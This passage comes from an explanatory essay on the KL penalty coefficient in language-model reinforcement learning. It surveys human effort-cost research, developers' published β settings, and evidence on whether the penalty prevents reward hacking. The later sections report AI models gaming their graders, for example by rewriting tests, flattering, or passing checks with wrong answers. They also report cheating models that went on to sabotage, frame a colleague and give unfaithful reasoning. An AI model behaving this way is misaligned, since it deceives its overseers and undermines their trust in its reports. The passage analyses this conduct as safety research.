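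Audiffren and colleagues cite long-term studies linking self-control in childhood to later antisocial behaviour and crime, and the usual finding is that children with better control offend less. These differences between people also complicate the idea that a high control cost protects others, because if it did, people who find self-control easy should do more harm. Much ordinary crime is impulsive, so being able to override an impulse helps prevent it. A control cost might still hinder a patient fraudster, but these studies give no reason to expect that people with higher costs are safer overall.

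### Drugs and training

Drugs can change how people weigh effort against reward. In *Dopamine promotes cognitive effort by biasing the benefits versus costs of cognitive work* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues gave about 50 healthy young adults a placebo, the stimulant methylphenidate (Ritalin) and the drug sulpiride on different days. Participants chose between easier and harder memory tasks for different amounts of money. People whose brains produced more dopamine in the caudate nucleus, a region involved in motivation, were more willing to take the harder task. Both drugs increased willingness among people who produced less. The choices suggested that dopamine made people give more weight to the money and less to the effort.

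This is the closest people come to turning β down, but it is crude, and its effect depends on the person's brain chemistry. It may not improve their work, either. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman and colleagues tested 40 healthy adults on methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine and a placebo. Participants had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit. On the drugs, they spent longer and tried more combinations, but they chose less systematically and ended up with less valuable sets. A lower aversion to effort does not by itself make someone better at a complicated plan, whether or not the plan is honest.

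Practice has longer-lasting effects. Audiffren and colleagues reviewed 63 meta-analyses and found that training improved performance on tasks requiring control, with effects ranging from small to large. Better performance does not show that control costs less, since trained people may simply be more skilful. Audiffren and colleagues suggest that training could lower the cost by making the brain more efficient, or that people could learn to value effort after repeatedly earning large rewards for it.

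In *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (2022), Clay and colleagues tested whether effort can become attractive in this way. In the laboratory, they paid some of 121 participants according to their effort on a memory task, as estimated from cardiovascular measurements. All the participants then chose the difficulty of their next set of arithmetic problems, knowing they would earn nothing for solving them. Those whose pay had depended on effort chose harder problems. Online experiments with 1,457 other people gave similar results overall. Rewarding effort therefore reduced later avoidance of it, at least for a while, but this could be because people valued effort more or because it cost them less.

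### Changeable, but not at will

The human cost of cognitive control is not fixed, since it grows over a long day and differs from person to person. Stimulants and past rewards also alter how readily people accept effort, although experimenters cannot always tell whether the cost or the benefit has changed.

There is better evidence that people cannot directly control the cost. The hard group in Wiehler's experiment came to prefer easier options without reporting any more fatigue than the easy group, and Maramotti's volunteers did not clearly weaken their reading habit when told to try as hard as they could. People can change the cost indirectly, such as by resting, practising or taking a drug, and others can reward them for effort, but these methods take time or have unpredictable effects. None of these studies suggests that a person can choose a value for the cost and immediately act on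 it.

Researchers do not know whether the cost can reach zero. A brain that does more work may always use some extra energy, but a fraction of a watt might not affect anyone's decisions. Otto and colleagues discuss flow, a state in which people concentrate intensely without feeling much effort. A person in flow might still be more likely to choose a familiar action than an unfamiliar one of equal value, so control could have a cost even when it feels effortless. Otto and colleagues conclude that researchers do not yet agree on where effort costs come from. They also warn that when theories connect the KL divergence to energy, the connection is an approximation that leaves out some of the brain's biology.

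### A test for a metabolic floor

To find out whether metabolism sets a minimum cost, researchers would have to remove every other reason people avoid control. They could start by training volunteers for months to name the ink colours of words, until the volunteers stopped lowering the extra wage they asked for when the word and its ink colour clashed. The auction would have to accept wages of zero and below. The experimenters would also have to leave nothing more attractive to do in the room and promise, truthfully, that no more work would follow that day, so that nobody had a reason to save energy or attention for later.

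The experimenters would measure energy use in the prefrontal cortex before, during and after the task, which would provide the baseline that the glutamate study lacked. *Cognitive demand as a neurometabolic stress test in diabetes-associated cognitive impairment* proposes such measurements at several levels of difficulty, interpreted alongside people's performance. To test cause as well as correlation, the experimenters could use an infusion to hold blood sugar at slightly different levels on different days, all within the healthy range, without telling the volunteers which level they were getting. Glutamate would be a poor measure here because glucose infusions can raise it too, as Möller notes.

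If the extra wage settled above zero and rose when the brain had less fuel, metabolism would be keeping it from falling further. If it settled above zero but did not respond to the fuel supply, something else would be responsible, perhaps interference between tasks. To examine whether the cost is informational, Otto and colleagues suggest calculating the KL divergence between patterns of brain activity before and after each letter or word appears. In their simulated networks, this divergence was larger for the harder memory task. If the wage followed the divergence and not glucose use, that would support an informational cost over an energetic one.

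The strongest evidence against a metabolic floor would be that people require an extra wage of about zero to act against a habit, even though their brains still use extra energy to do it. No experiment can measure a wage precisely enough to prove that the cost has vanished, but one could show that after enough practice people will act against a habit for less than a cent.

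## How developers set the coefficient in practice

The KL coefficient is one number in a training script. In published training recipes, developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, use a far smaller coefficient than Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019, and many use none. They usually say that the penalty holds back learning. Some developers who train models for other purposes still use the older, larger values.

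### From 0.1 to zero

Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 or 0.03 for their summaries. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports a value of 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained one of its reasoning models, R1-Zero, from a base model without first showing it worked examples, because its researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws 16 answers to each question, scores them with an automatic check and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers became much longer.

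Long answers give a developer a reason to lower β, because the penalty adds up over tokens. Suppose training shifts a model by an average of 0.1 nats per token. A 50-token summary then diverges by 5 nats, for a penalty of 0.5 at β = 0.1. A 10,000-token chain of reasoning diverges by 1,000 nats, for a penalty of 100 at the same β. When half the answers to a question are right, GRPO's normalised rewards for a right and a wrong answer differ by only 2, which a penalty of 100 would overwhelm. Lowering β to 0.001 reduces the penalty to 1, so the model still has something to gain. This calculation is an inference from the formula.

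Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University removed the penalty altogether in *DAPO*, a training method published in March 2025. They note that developers training a model on human preferences want to adjust it without moving it far from where it began. A model that learns to reason at length can move a long way, so they consider the restriction unnecessary. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats one of Ziegler and colleagues' reasons for the penalty, that a learned reward model makes errors. That reason also applies less here, because the ByteDance group uses an automatic check that rewards only correct final answers to mathematics problems, although such a check can make errors too.

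The group discusses only mathematical ability and does not consider whether the original model had behaviors worth keeping. Their results do not show how much the removal helped. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 50% on AIME with their method, compared with 30% with ordinary GRPO, but they attribute the gain to five other changes, such as skipping questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

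Many of the groups that tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results also dropped the penalty. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (May 2025) reviewed these projects in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*. Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo and Skywork-OR1 trained without the penalty, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it, and projects in both groups reported strong results. Another method, GPG, removes the reference model entirely, which makes training easier to scale up because a KL penalty requires a second model to score every token.

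DeepSeek later varied the strength of the penalty by domain. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reports that different domains benefit from different strengths, and that a weak penalty, or none, can improve performance in mathematics.

DeepSeek also used KL divergence to combine specialist models into its next model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek first trained specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, using GRPO with settings close to its earlier ones. It then trained the final model to imitate more than ten of them by minimising its KL divergence from each. This last stage has no reward to weigh against the divergence, so the KL constraint is in effect as strong as it can be. But it keeps the model close to specialists that reinforcement learning has already moved away from the base model, so it preserves whatever they learned, good or bad.

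Smaller projects published in 2026 range from no penalty to the strength that Ziegler and colleagues used. *DeepTool* (2026) sets β to zero when training a model to use software tools while it reasons. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which describes a system that assists with peer review of scientific papers, sets β to 0.1 and keeps the reference policy frozen, to preserve the model's existing abilities and prevent over-optimisation.

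| Recipe | Date | KL coefficient | Stated reason or related choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 2025 | 0.001 | Developers replace the reference policy every 400 steps |
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | None | Reasoning models can move far from their start |
| Skywork-OR1, in Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | None | The penalty kept the model too close to the reference |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Varies by domain | A weak penalty or none can help in mathematics |
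| *DeepTool* | May 2026 | 0 | Developers limit the size of each update instead |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 2026 | Specialists close to earlier settings | The final model imitates the specialists |
| *ReviewGuard* | June 2026 | 0.1 | Preserves abilities and prevents over-optimisation |

The same β can have different effects in different recipes because developers scale rewards differently. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers divide rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. If only one of 16 answers is right, this widens the gap between right and wrong from 1 to about 4.1. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, they subtract the average but do not divide, so the gap stays at 1. At the same β, the KL penalty on such a question would be about four times as strong relative to the reward in *DeepSeek-V3.2*.

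These recipes come mostly from developers who publish their models. Leading closed laboratories seldom disclose their KL settings. The ByteDance group complained that both OpenAI, with its reasoning model o1, and DeepSeek had concealed key training details. Zhang and colleagues also noted that DeepSeek had not released its training configuration, though a revised version of DeepSeek's report now gives the coefficient. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in December 2025 that the performance gap between closed and open models seemed to be widening. Developers may therefore train the most capable agents in ways that no public recipe describes.

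### Training with and without the penalty

Training the same model with and without the KL penalty gives better evidence than comparing finished projects. Zhang and colleagues describe such a test, which the Skywork-OR1 developers ran on a seven-billion-parameter model. With the penalty, the model's divergence from the reference model quickly fell toward zero. This limited its exploration of new answers, and its AIME score levelled off. The Open-Reasoner-Zero developers found that the penalty could greatly restrict the growth in answer length that usually accompanies better reasoning.

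The finished models' scores do not show whether training with or without the penalty is better. Skywork-OR1's 32-billion-parameter model, trained without the penalty, scored 79.7% on AIME, up from 72.6% for the model it started from. Light-R1's 14-billion-parameter model, trained with the penalty, scored 74.0%, compared with 69.7% for DeepSeek's model of that size. The projects used different starting models and training data, and Light-R1 also trained its model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning.

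In GRPO, the KL penalty can take over on easy questions. If all 16 answers to a question are right, none is better than average, so the reward doesn't change the model. The penalty still applies, and it moves the model back toward the reference policy. The Skywork-OR1 developers discard such groups, partly because they believe that updating on the penalty alone makes training less stable. Discarding them reduces the reference policy's influence even if β stays the same.

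Removing the penalty can also ruin training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports experiments with small models trained from scratch and rewarded only at the end of each task. GRPO learned with β = 0.04, but with β = 0 its error rose as training went on. The penalty in these experiments measured distance from a recent copy of the model, the one that had produced the current batch of answers. It did not preserve an original way of acting, because the models had none. GRPO updates the model several times on each batch, and without the penalty the model can drift so far from that copy that the batch can no longer be used to tell which changes would help.

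A KL penalty may keep training stable without keeping the model close to its original behaviour. It may also delay instability rather than prevent it, as in the ARMOR experiments.

Sometimes the penalty itself makes training unstable. To save computing time, programs usually estimate the divergence from the tokens the model happens to produce. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a common estimate overcorrects when the model has made a token far less likely than it is under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy makes a token 1,000 times as likely as the current policy does. By the paper's equations, the usual estimate pushes the token's probability back up with a weight of 999, while the corrected version uses a weight of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The paper reports that the oversized pushes add noise and can degrade the model's text. Some developers who found the penalty harmful may therefore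 have been using a poor estimate, though nobody has shown how often this happened.

The scores of the reasoning model R1-Zero improved during training, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek addressed this in the full R1 model without raising β. It first trained the model on examples of readable reasoning, then added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but the developers kept it because people preferred the results. A targeted reward like this preserves one feature of the model's default behavior with little effect on learning, but developers have to notice that the feature is missing and find a way to measure it. A KL penalty doesn't require this, because it discourages every departure from the default, including those nobody thought to check for.

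### Clipping, small steps and a model's own answers

Even with β set to zero, most of these recipes restrain each update through clipping, which limits how much the update can gain by changing a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, if a token had a probability of 1% when the model produced the batch, raising it above 1.2% brings no further gain. The ByteDance group found that this made it too hard for unusual tokens to become common, so they raised the upper limit to 28%. DeepSeek used a much looser limit in the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, where a token's probability could grow to 11 times its starting value before clipping applied. It reported that a tighter limit hurt performance and a looser one risked instability.

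Clipping slows the policy's change but does little to limit how far it moves in total. If a token's probability rises by the full 28% with each new batch of answers, it goes from 1% to over 60% in 17 batches. With a 20% limit this takes 23 batches, and with DeepSeek's limit it takes two. R1-Zero's training used about 650 batches. *DeepTool* describes clipping as a way to prevent excessive deviation from the reference policy, but the limit applies only to the change since the last batch, so after enough batches the model can end up any distance from the reference policy. If the developer updates the model only once per batch, clipping has no effect, because the policy has not yet changed when the limit is checked.

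Small learning rates, which set how far each update moves the network's weights, also slow the change but, like clipping, don't limit how large it can eventually become. DeepSeek used a rate of 0.000003 for R1's reinforcement learning, while the rate in the original training of its largest V4 model peaked at 0.0002. The two runs used different optimisation methods, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

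Another restraint is that in reinforcement learning, a model mostly learns from answers it has produced itself, so an answer it never gives can never receive a reward. R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers during training. In that many attempts, an answer with a one-in-a-million chance would appear about five times, while one with a one-in-a-trillion chance would almost certainly never appear. This restraint can weaken during training, because rewarding one answer may make a stranger one more likely.

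Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether this keeps a model close to its starting point without a KL penalty. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained some models with GRPO, rewarding success and setting β to zero, and others with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy answers supplied from outside. When both sets did equally well on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while the supervised models lost many of theirs. The GRPO models also had a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

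Unlike ordinary copying, GRPO trains on the model's own answers and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues tested one method that copies only the model's own correct answers and another that learns from both right and wrong answers taken from outside. The first kept the model close to its original version, as GRPO did, and the second moved it away, as ordinary copying did. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than whether the method learned from wrong ones.

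They then used a small image classifier to test what predicts forgetting. The task was to label a digit as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so many different policies were equally successful. A curve based on KL divergence from the original model explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. When the researchers gave the copying method the correct labels closest to the original classifier's outputs, it forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents these results as complementing its own explanation, which also starts from the use of a model's own answers.

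Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions and with rewards of one or zero, this kind of training ends at the policy closest to the starting point among those that always succeed. In Dymetman's example, the three correct answers would keep their original proportions, even with β at zero throughout. Real training can fall short of this. When the ByteDance group used ordinary GRPO, answers to some questions became nearly identical. They call this problem entropy collapse, and it was one reason they raised the upper clipping limit.

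A more serious limitation for protection against harm is that the theorem compares only policies that earn the full reward, so it favours familiar behaviour only when that behaviour earns as much reward as any alternative. If false records earn the reward and honest ones do not, the closest policy that earns the full reward falsifies every record. An explicit penalty with a large enough β would keep the policy from falsifying every record, because it weighs the reward against the distance. The experiments measured losses in abilities such as general knowledge and coding, but did not test whether models kept habits of honesty or caution. Shenfeld and colleagues note that they do not know whether their results hold for the largest models.

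### Replacing the reference policy

A developer can also keep β constant and change the default. During R1-Zero's 10,400-step training run, DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. After each replacement, the penalty measured only how far the model had moved since then.

In the ideal case, where the model reaches the best policy in every period and the rewards stay the same, each period multiplies an action's odds by the same factor. After n periods, the policy is the one that a single period would have produced with β divided by n. For the walker with a 1% default probability of turning right, a reward advantage of 5 and β = 2, the probabilities are as follows.

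| Periods completed | Probability of turning right | Equivalent β with a fixed default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 2 |
| 2 | 60% | 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 0.5 |

On this reasoning, 26 periods at β = 0.001 would be equivalent to one long period at about 0.00004. R1-Zero may not have reached the ideal policy in each period, so its effective β may have been higher. Either way, a published β is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how often the reference policy changes.

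Some developers move the reference even more often. Zhang and colleagues report that the Kimi team trained a 72-billion-parameter model with a penalty on its distance from the version that produced the latest answers. The penalty in the *Target Policy Optimization* experiments worked the same way. Both penalties limit how fast the model changes, much as clipping does, but neither resists a long series of small changes in the same direction.

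Replacing the reference policy makes a machine's default more like a human habit, which also follows behaviour. But in Piray and Daw's model, a person's old habits fade only gradually, whereas a replaced reference policy loses all its influence at once. If the agent had started to falsify records in half of all cases before the replacement, the penalty would then discourage a return to honesty as strongly as further falsification.

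### Changing the strength after training

Someone who has both the trained model and its reference policy can change the anchor strength without training again. In the ideal case, dividing the trained probabilities by the default ones recovers exp(reward/β), apart from a constant. Raising that ratio to a power k and multiplying it by the default gives

π₀(a) · [ π(a) / π₀(a) ]ᵏ ∝ π₀(a) · exp( k · r(a) / β )

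which is the ideal policy for a coefficient of β/k. A machine that learned to turn right 60% of the time at β = 1 would do so 11% of the time with k = 0.5 and 99.6% of the time with k = 2. These are the rates that training at β = 2 and β = 0.5 would have produced. At k = 0, the machine returns to its default.

This method is only approximate for language models. An exact version would require rescaling the probabilities of all possible replies, and mixing the two models one token at a time gives a somewhat different result. The method also requires running both models for every token. Values of k above 1 exaggerate whatever training changed, including its mistakes. If the developer trained with β = 0, the ratio no longer has this connection to the reward, although values of k between 0 and 1 still give a model between the old one and the new one.

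The method would let an operator choose a different anchor strength for each request, such as a stronger anchor for payments and a weaker one for brainstorming. It would also let anyone with both sets of weights undo the developer's choice, and a minimum β that applied only to training could not prevent this.

Operators more often adjust how a program selects tokens from the finished model. Lowering the temperature setting shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. DeepSeek reduced it from 1 to 0.7 in the second reinforcement-learning stage of R1 because higher values produced incoherent text. If a model were choosing between two tokens, that reduction would lower a 1% probability to about 0.14%. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, and discards the rest. The ByteDance group used a total of 70% when testing its model,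 so a token with a 1% probability could not be selected if more likely tokens already reached that total.

Unlike a KL penalty on a language model, top-p sampling can rule out an act completely. But top-p sampling and temperature both depend on a token's probability in the trained model, not the default. If training has raised the probability of a harmful act from 1% to 90%, lowering the temperature raises it further, and top-p sampling with a 70% threshold removes every alternative.

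## Whether a stronger penalty prevents harm

Lowering β matters for safety only if a higher β would have prevented some harm. Most of the evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns high measured reward in a way its designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts cases by what the model exploits, from stylistic features that raters tend to like, such as length and flattery, to the scoring software itself, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests that grade it. The KL penalty distinguishes these cases only by how likely they are under the default. Flattery is common in human writing, so a model can drift toward it with only a small penalty, while rewriting a test is rarer and incurs a larger one.

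### Why true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the terms of this research in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so they let one large reward model, the "gold" model, stand in for human judgement. They trained other reward models to imitate it, then trained language models to score well on the imitations. As a language model moved away from its starting point, its score on the imitation kept rising. Its gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

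gain in gold score = d · (a − b · ln d), where d = √KL

and a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the gain peaks at a divergence of about 7 nats and is back to zero at about 55.

The KL penalty slowed the model's movement along this curve but did not measurably raise the curve. At the same divergence, penalised models scored higher than unpenalised ones on the imitation but no better on the gold model. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

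The exponential formula produces a similar rise and fall. Suppose that by default 89.9% of a model's replies are ordinary, 10% are good and 0.1% exploit the reward model. The reward model scores these replies 0, 1 and 2 respectively, but their true values are 0, 1 and −1.

| β | Good replies | Exploiting replies | Measured reward | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
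| 1 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 62% | 18% | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 39% | 58% | 1.56 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 2.00 | −0.99 |

Raising the KL coefficient β from 0.1 to 0.3 turns a harmful model into a useful one, but raising it further to 1 halves the benefit. The best value depends on how common the exploit is and how much the reward model overrates it, and a developer who knew both would probably fix the reward model rather than tune β.

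Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive a general version of this result in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They compare two ideal models with the same β, one trained on the true reward and one on a flawed reward, and calculate how much true reward the second model loses. The loss depends on exp(error/β) for each reply, where the error is the amount by which the flawed reward overrates that reply. An error of 0.5 multiplies a reply's odds relative to an accurately rated one by 1.6 at β = 1. At the two values Ziegler and colleagues chose for their summaries, it multiplies them by 148 (β = 0.1) and by about 17 million (β = 0.03). Overrating every reply equally has no effect, and the loss stops growing once the model always chooses the most overrated reply.

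They also prove that averaging several reward models reduces the loss, at a rate proportional to one over the square root of the number of models. The models' errors must cancel out on average, so averaging does not help when every model has the same blind spot. Their experiments concern a different part of the theory, the limit on how much reward a model can gain for a given divergence. Two common reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of that limit on summarisation and safety tasks. Real training can therefore move a model further from its default than the formula requires for the same reward.

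### Errors too large for any β

All the errors in the table are small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers rewards that are occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare slowly, as with wealth or the size of earthquakes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn unlimited measured reward at a tiny KL divergence while doing no more real good than the default.

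Suppose that under the default policy, the chance of a measured reward above t is 1/t² for large t, and that these extreme scores are all errors. A new policy follows the default except in a small fraction p of cases, when it picks a reply that scores above t. Its average measured reward rises by about p · t or more, while its KL divergence from the default is at most p · ln(p · t²).

If t is a million and p is one in a thousand, measured reward rises by at least about 1,000 for a divergence of only 0.02 nats. The policy still gives the same replies as the default 999 times in 1,000, so their true quality has hardly changed. If measured reward instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats could raise it by no more than about 0.2.

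A larger β does not solve the problem, because the policy can shift probability towards still rarer scores. With t at ten billion and p at one in 100,000, measured reward rises by about 100,000 and the divergence falls to 0.00035 nats. At β = 1 million, the penalty is only about 345. For a reward like this, the KL-penalised objective has no maximum at any β.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, weakening the penalty can yield ever larger real gains. When they searched for extreme scores in openly available reward models, the results were consistent with light tails. Their theorem about heavy-tailed errors therefore matters for rewards that developers might use in future, but does not explain the reward hacking they see now. Such errors might arise if an agent were rewarded in proportion to its trading profits, for example, but they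 cannot arise when the reward can only be zero or one.

### When a hack earns the same as a correct answer

Many developers now train on rewards of zero or one, which cause a different problem. A wrong answer that passes the automatic check gets the same reward as a correct one, so the ideal policy keeps the two in their default proportions, as it did with the correct answers in Dymetman's example.

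Suppose a model answers correctly 9% of the time, fools the check 1% of the time and fails otherwise. At β = 1, the ideal policy is correct 21% of the time and hacks 2.3% of the time. At β = 0.3, the figures are 68% and 7.6%, and as β approaches zero they approach 90% and 10%. A stronger penalty reduces hacks and correct answers in the same proportion, so a tenth of the answers that pass the check are hacks at every β above zero.

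Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested how far real training departs from this ideal. They used a toy two-layer network with 101,706 parameters that answers 64 single-digit multiplication problems. Only 100 answers are possible, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the check accepted the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer, which counted as a hack. Before reinforcement learning, the network was right 44% of the time, and hacks made up about 13% of the answers that passed.

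When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training without a KL penalty cut the hacks' share to 2.5%. The network uses the same weights for every problem, so training on the 63 problems where a given wrong answer is rejected also makes that answer less likely on the one problem where it is accepted. Raising β to 0.3 removed this benefit because the penalty preserved the network's original mixture of right answers and hacks. The network still learned a great deal of multiplication, but its accuracy reached 82.1% instead of 97.8%.

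The opposite can happen when all 64 problems accept the same wrong answer, because then none of them makes that answer less likely. At one learning rate, training without a penalty raised the hacks' share in all ten repetitions, by an average of 60 percentage points. At a learning rate a third as large, the average rise was about 3 points, and the results varied widely. Li and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps only when the original mixture is better than the one training would otherwise reach. They planted the hacks themselves, and they do not know whether the pattern holds in full-sized language models.

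A developer cannot tell from the rewards alone which of these situations applies. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for any method that relies only on the check. Two tasks can share a check that accepts answers of types A and B. In one task, the A answers are correct and the B answers are hacks, while in the other it is the reverse. Training produces identical models in both cases, with or without a KL penalty. Any change that makes hacks rarer in one task makes correct answers rarer in the other, so no method that relies only on the check can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct answers.

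The KL penalty does limit how much hacking can change. In an idealised version of training with small, exact steps, reward minus β · KL never decreases. If a model starts at the reference policy and passes the check with probability p₀, its divergence can never exceed (1 − p₀)/β. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then gives

change in the probability of hacking ≤ √( (1 − p₀) / 2β )

For a model that starts with a 20% pass rate, this bound limits the change to 10 percentage points only if β is at least 40. At that strength, the ideal policy passes 20.4% of the time, so the model has learned almost nothing. Below β = 0.4, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points and places no limit on the change. The exponential formula's limit on the multiplier is more useful for rare hacks. At β = 0.5, it keeps a hack with a default probability of 1% below 7.4%. Both limits are relative to the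 default policy, so neither helps much if that policy already hacks often.

Moya and colleagues therefore recommend auditing some of the answers that the check accepts, which adds information that the check lacks. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to a rule, using a check that covered only the last two digits. After ordinary GRPO training, the model passed the check 99.4% of the time but was correct only 2.2% of the time. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct each update, the model was correct 95.2% of the time.

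Repairing the check can also work, but the result depends on which errors a developer repairs, not only on how many. In Li and colleagues' toy model, one repair removed a wrong answer that the check accepted on every problem. Another removed the same number of errors, but each was a wrong answer specific to one problem. Accuracy after training was higher with the first repair than with the second, by 8 points at one learning rate and 38 points at another.

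### Penalties compared on language models

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether the KL penalty prevents hacking in language models. Ackermann and colleagues compared it with a penalty on the reward gradient, which measures how quickly expected reward changes when the network's weights change slightly. They argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in a reply makes a large difference to its score. If true quality varies more smoothly, a sharp peak suggests that the score is wrong. Penalising the gradient steers training toward flatter regions without tying the model to its original behaviour.

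In one set of experiments, the researchers trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Some models were rewarded by a program that checked the final answer and the format. For others, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model read the correct answer and graded each reply from 1 to 5. The researchers searched for the best strength of each penalty, then measured true accuracy on new problems.

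| Training | 0.5B model, program | 1.5B model, program | 0.5B model, AI judge | 1.5B model, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the AI judge and no penalty, the larger model lost nearly all its mathematical ability. Models trained this way raised the judge's grades by adding unnecessary brackets and formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented the collapse, and the model became more accurate than before training. This is good evidence that anchoring can prevent a serious failure. When the reward came from the program, which was harder to exploit, the same penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one.

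The gradient penalty did better in every column, so a developer who gives up the KL penalty can still train with protection. But it does not protect against every kind of hack. Moya and colleagues point out that a check that accepts every answer has a gradient of zero everywhere, so the penalty would do nothing however many of the answers were wrong. In one of their simulations, hacking increased under a gradient penalty. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour a flat region where the reward is wrong, though they did not see this happen.

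They also found that replacing the reference policy during training does more than lower the effective β. On a summarisation task scored by a gold reward model, a one-billion-parameter model trained with replacements beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a model with a fixed reference. No value of β with a fixed reference matched this. They attribute the improvement to long training between replacements, which settles the model in flatter regions where the reward is more accurate. A weaker anchor to the original model can therefore coincide with less hacking. However, one of the four models they tested did equally well with a fixed reference.

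*Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained models to imitate human answers, then applied reinforcement learning with a KL penalty toward the imitating model. On a coding task based on the number puzzle Countdown, the rate of reward hacking stayed above 96% in every version with the penalty. A method that kept using human demonstrations during reinforcement learning reduced the rate to 1%.

The paper's explanation is that the penalty works token by token, while hacking is a property of the whole answer. A hacked program can reuse most of an honest one's fragments and so stay close to it in KL divergence. But the token-level terms add up to the divergence of the whole answer, so the underlying difficulty is that KL divergence measures how improbable an answer is, not its purpose. If the imitating model would hack once in 100 attempts, always hacking adds only 4.6 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty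 is less than 0.005, compared with a reward of 1 for passing.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Reward hacking could be more dangerous if it teaches a model to misbehave elsewhere. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models in coding environments where the models could cheat. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* recounts that the models that learned to cheat also engaged in sabotage and cooperated with malicious users in unrelated tests, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Anthropic found three remedies that worked, including preventing the hacks and making safety training more varied. A stronger KL penalty was not one of the three.

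Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated the work with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four models with between 7 billion and 120 billion parameters on difficult programming problems, described three ways to cheat, and asked the models not to use them. They tried β values of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four models learned to cheat at most of these values.

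The penalty had a small and inconsistent effect on wider misbehaviour. The 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned responses in 4.0% of tests on average when trained without the penalty and 4.3% when trained with it at β = 0.02. In a test where the model could frame a colleague, it did so 18% of the time with or without the penalty. Among the runs singled out as most misaligned, the highest average was 6.4%, for a 32-billion-parameter model trained without the penalty.

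A follow-up paper, *Preliminary investigation* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, June 2026), found significantly less wider misalignment in a model that learned to hack under the KL penalty than in one that learned without it. However, the penalised model's written reasoning reflected its behaviour less accurately, and when the researchers kept the penalty but rewarded reasoning that matched the answer, misalignment was significantly higher again. The penalty alone therefore does not seem to have stopped hacking from leading to wider misalignment. The researchers call the work preliminary, and they used only three simple exploits that worked on every problem.

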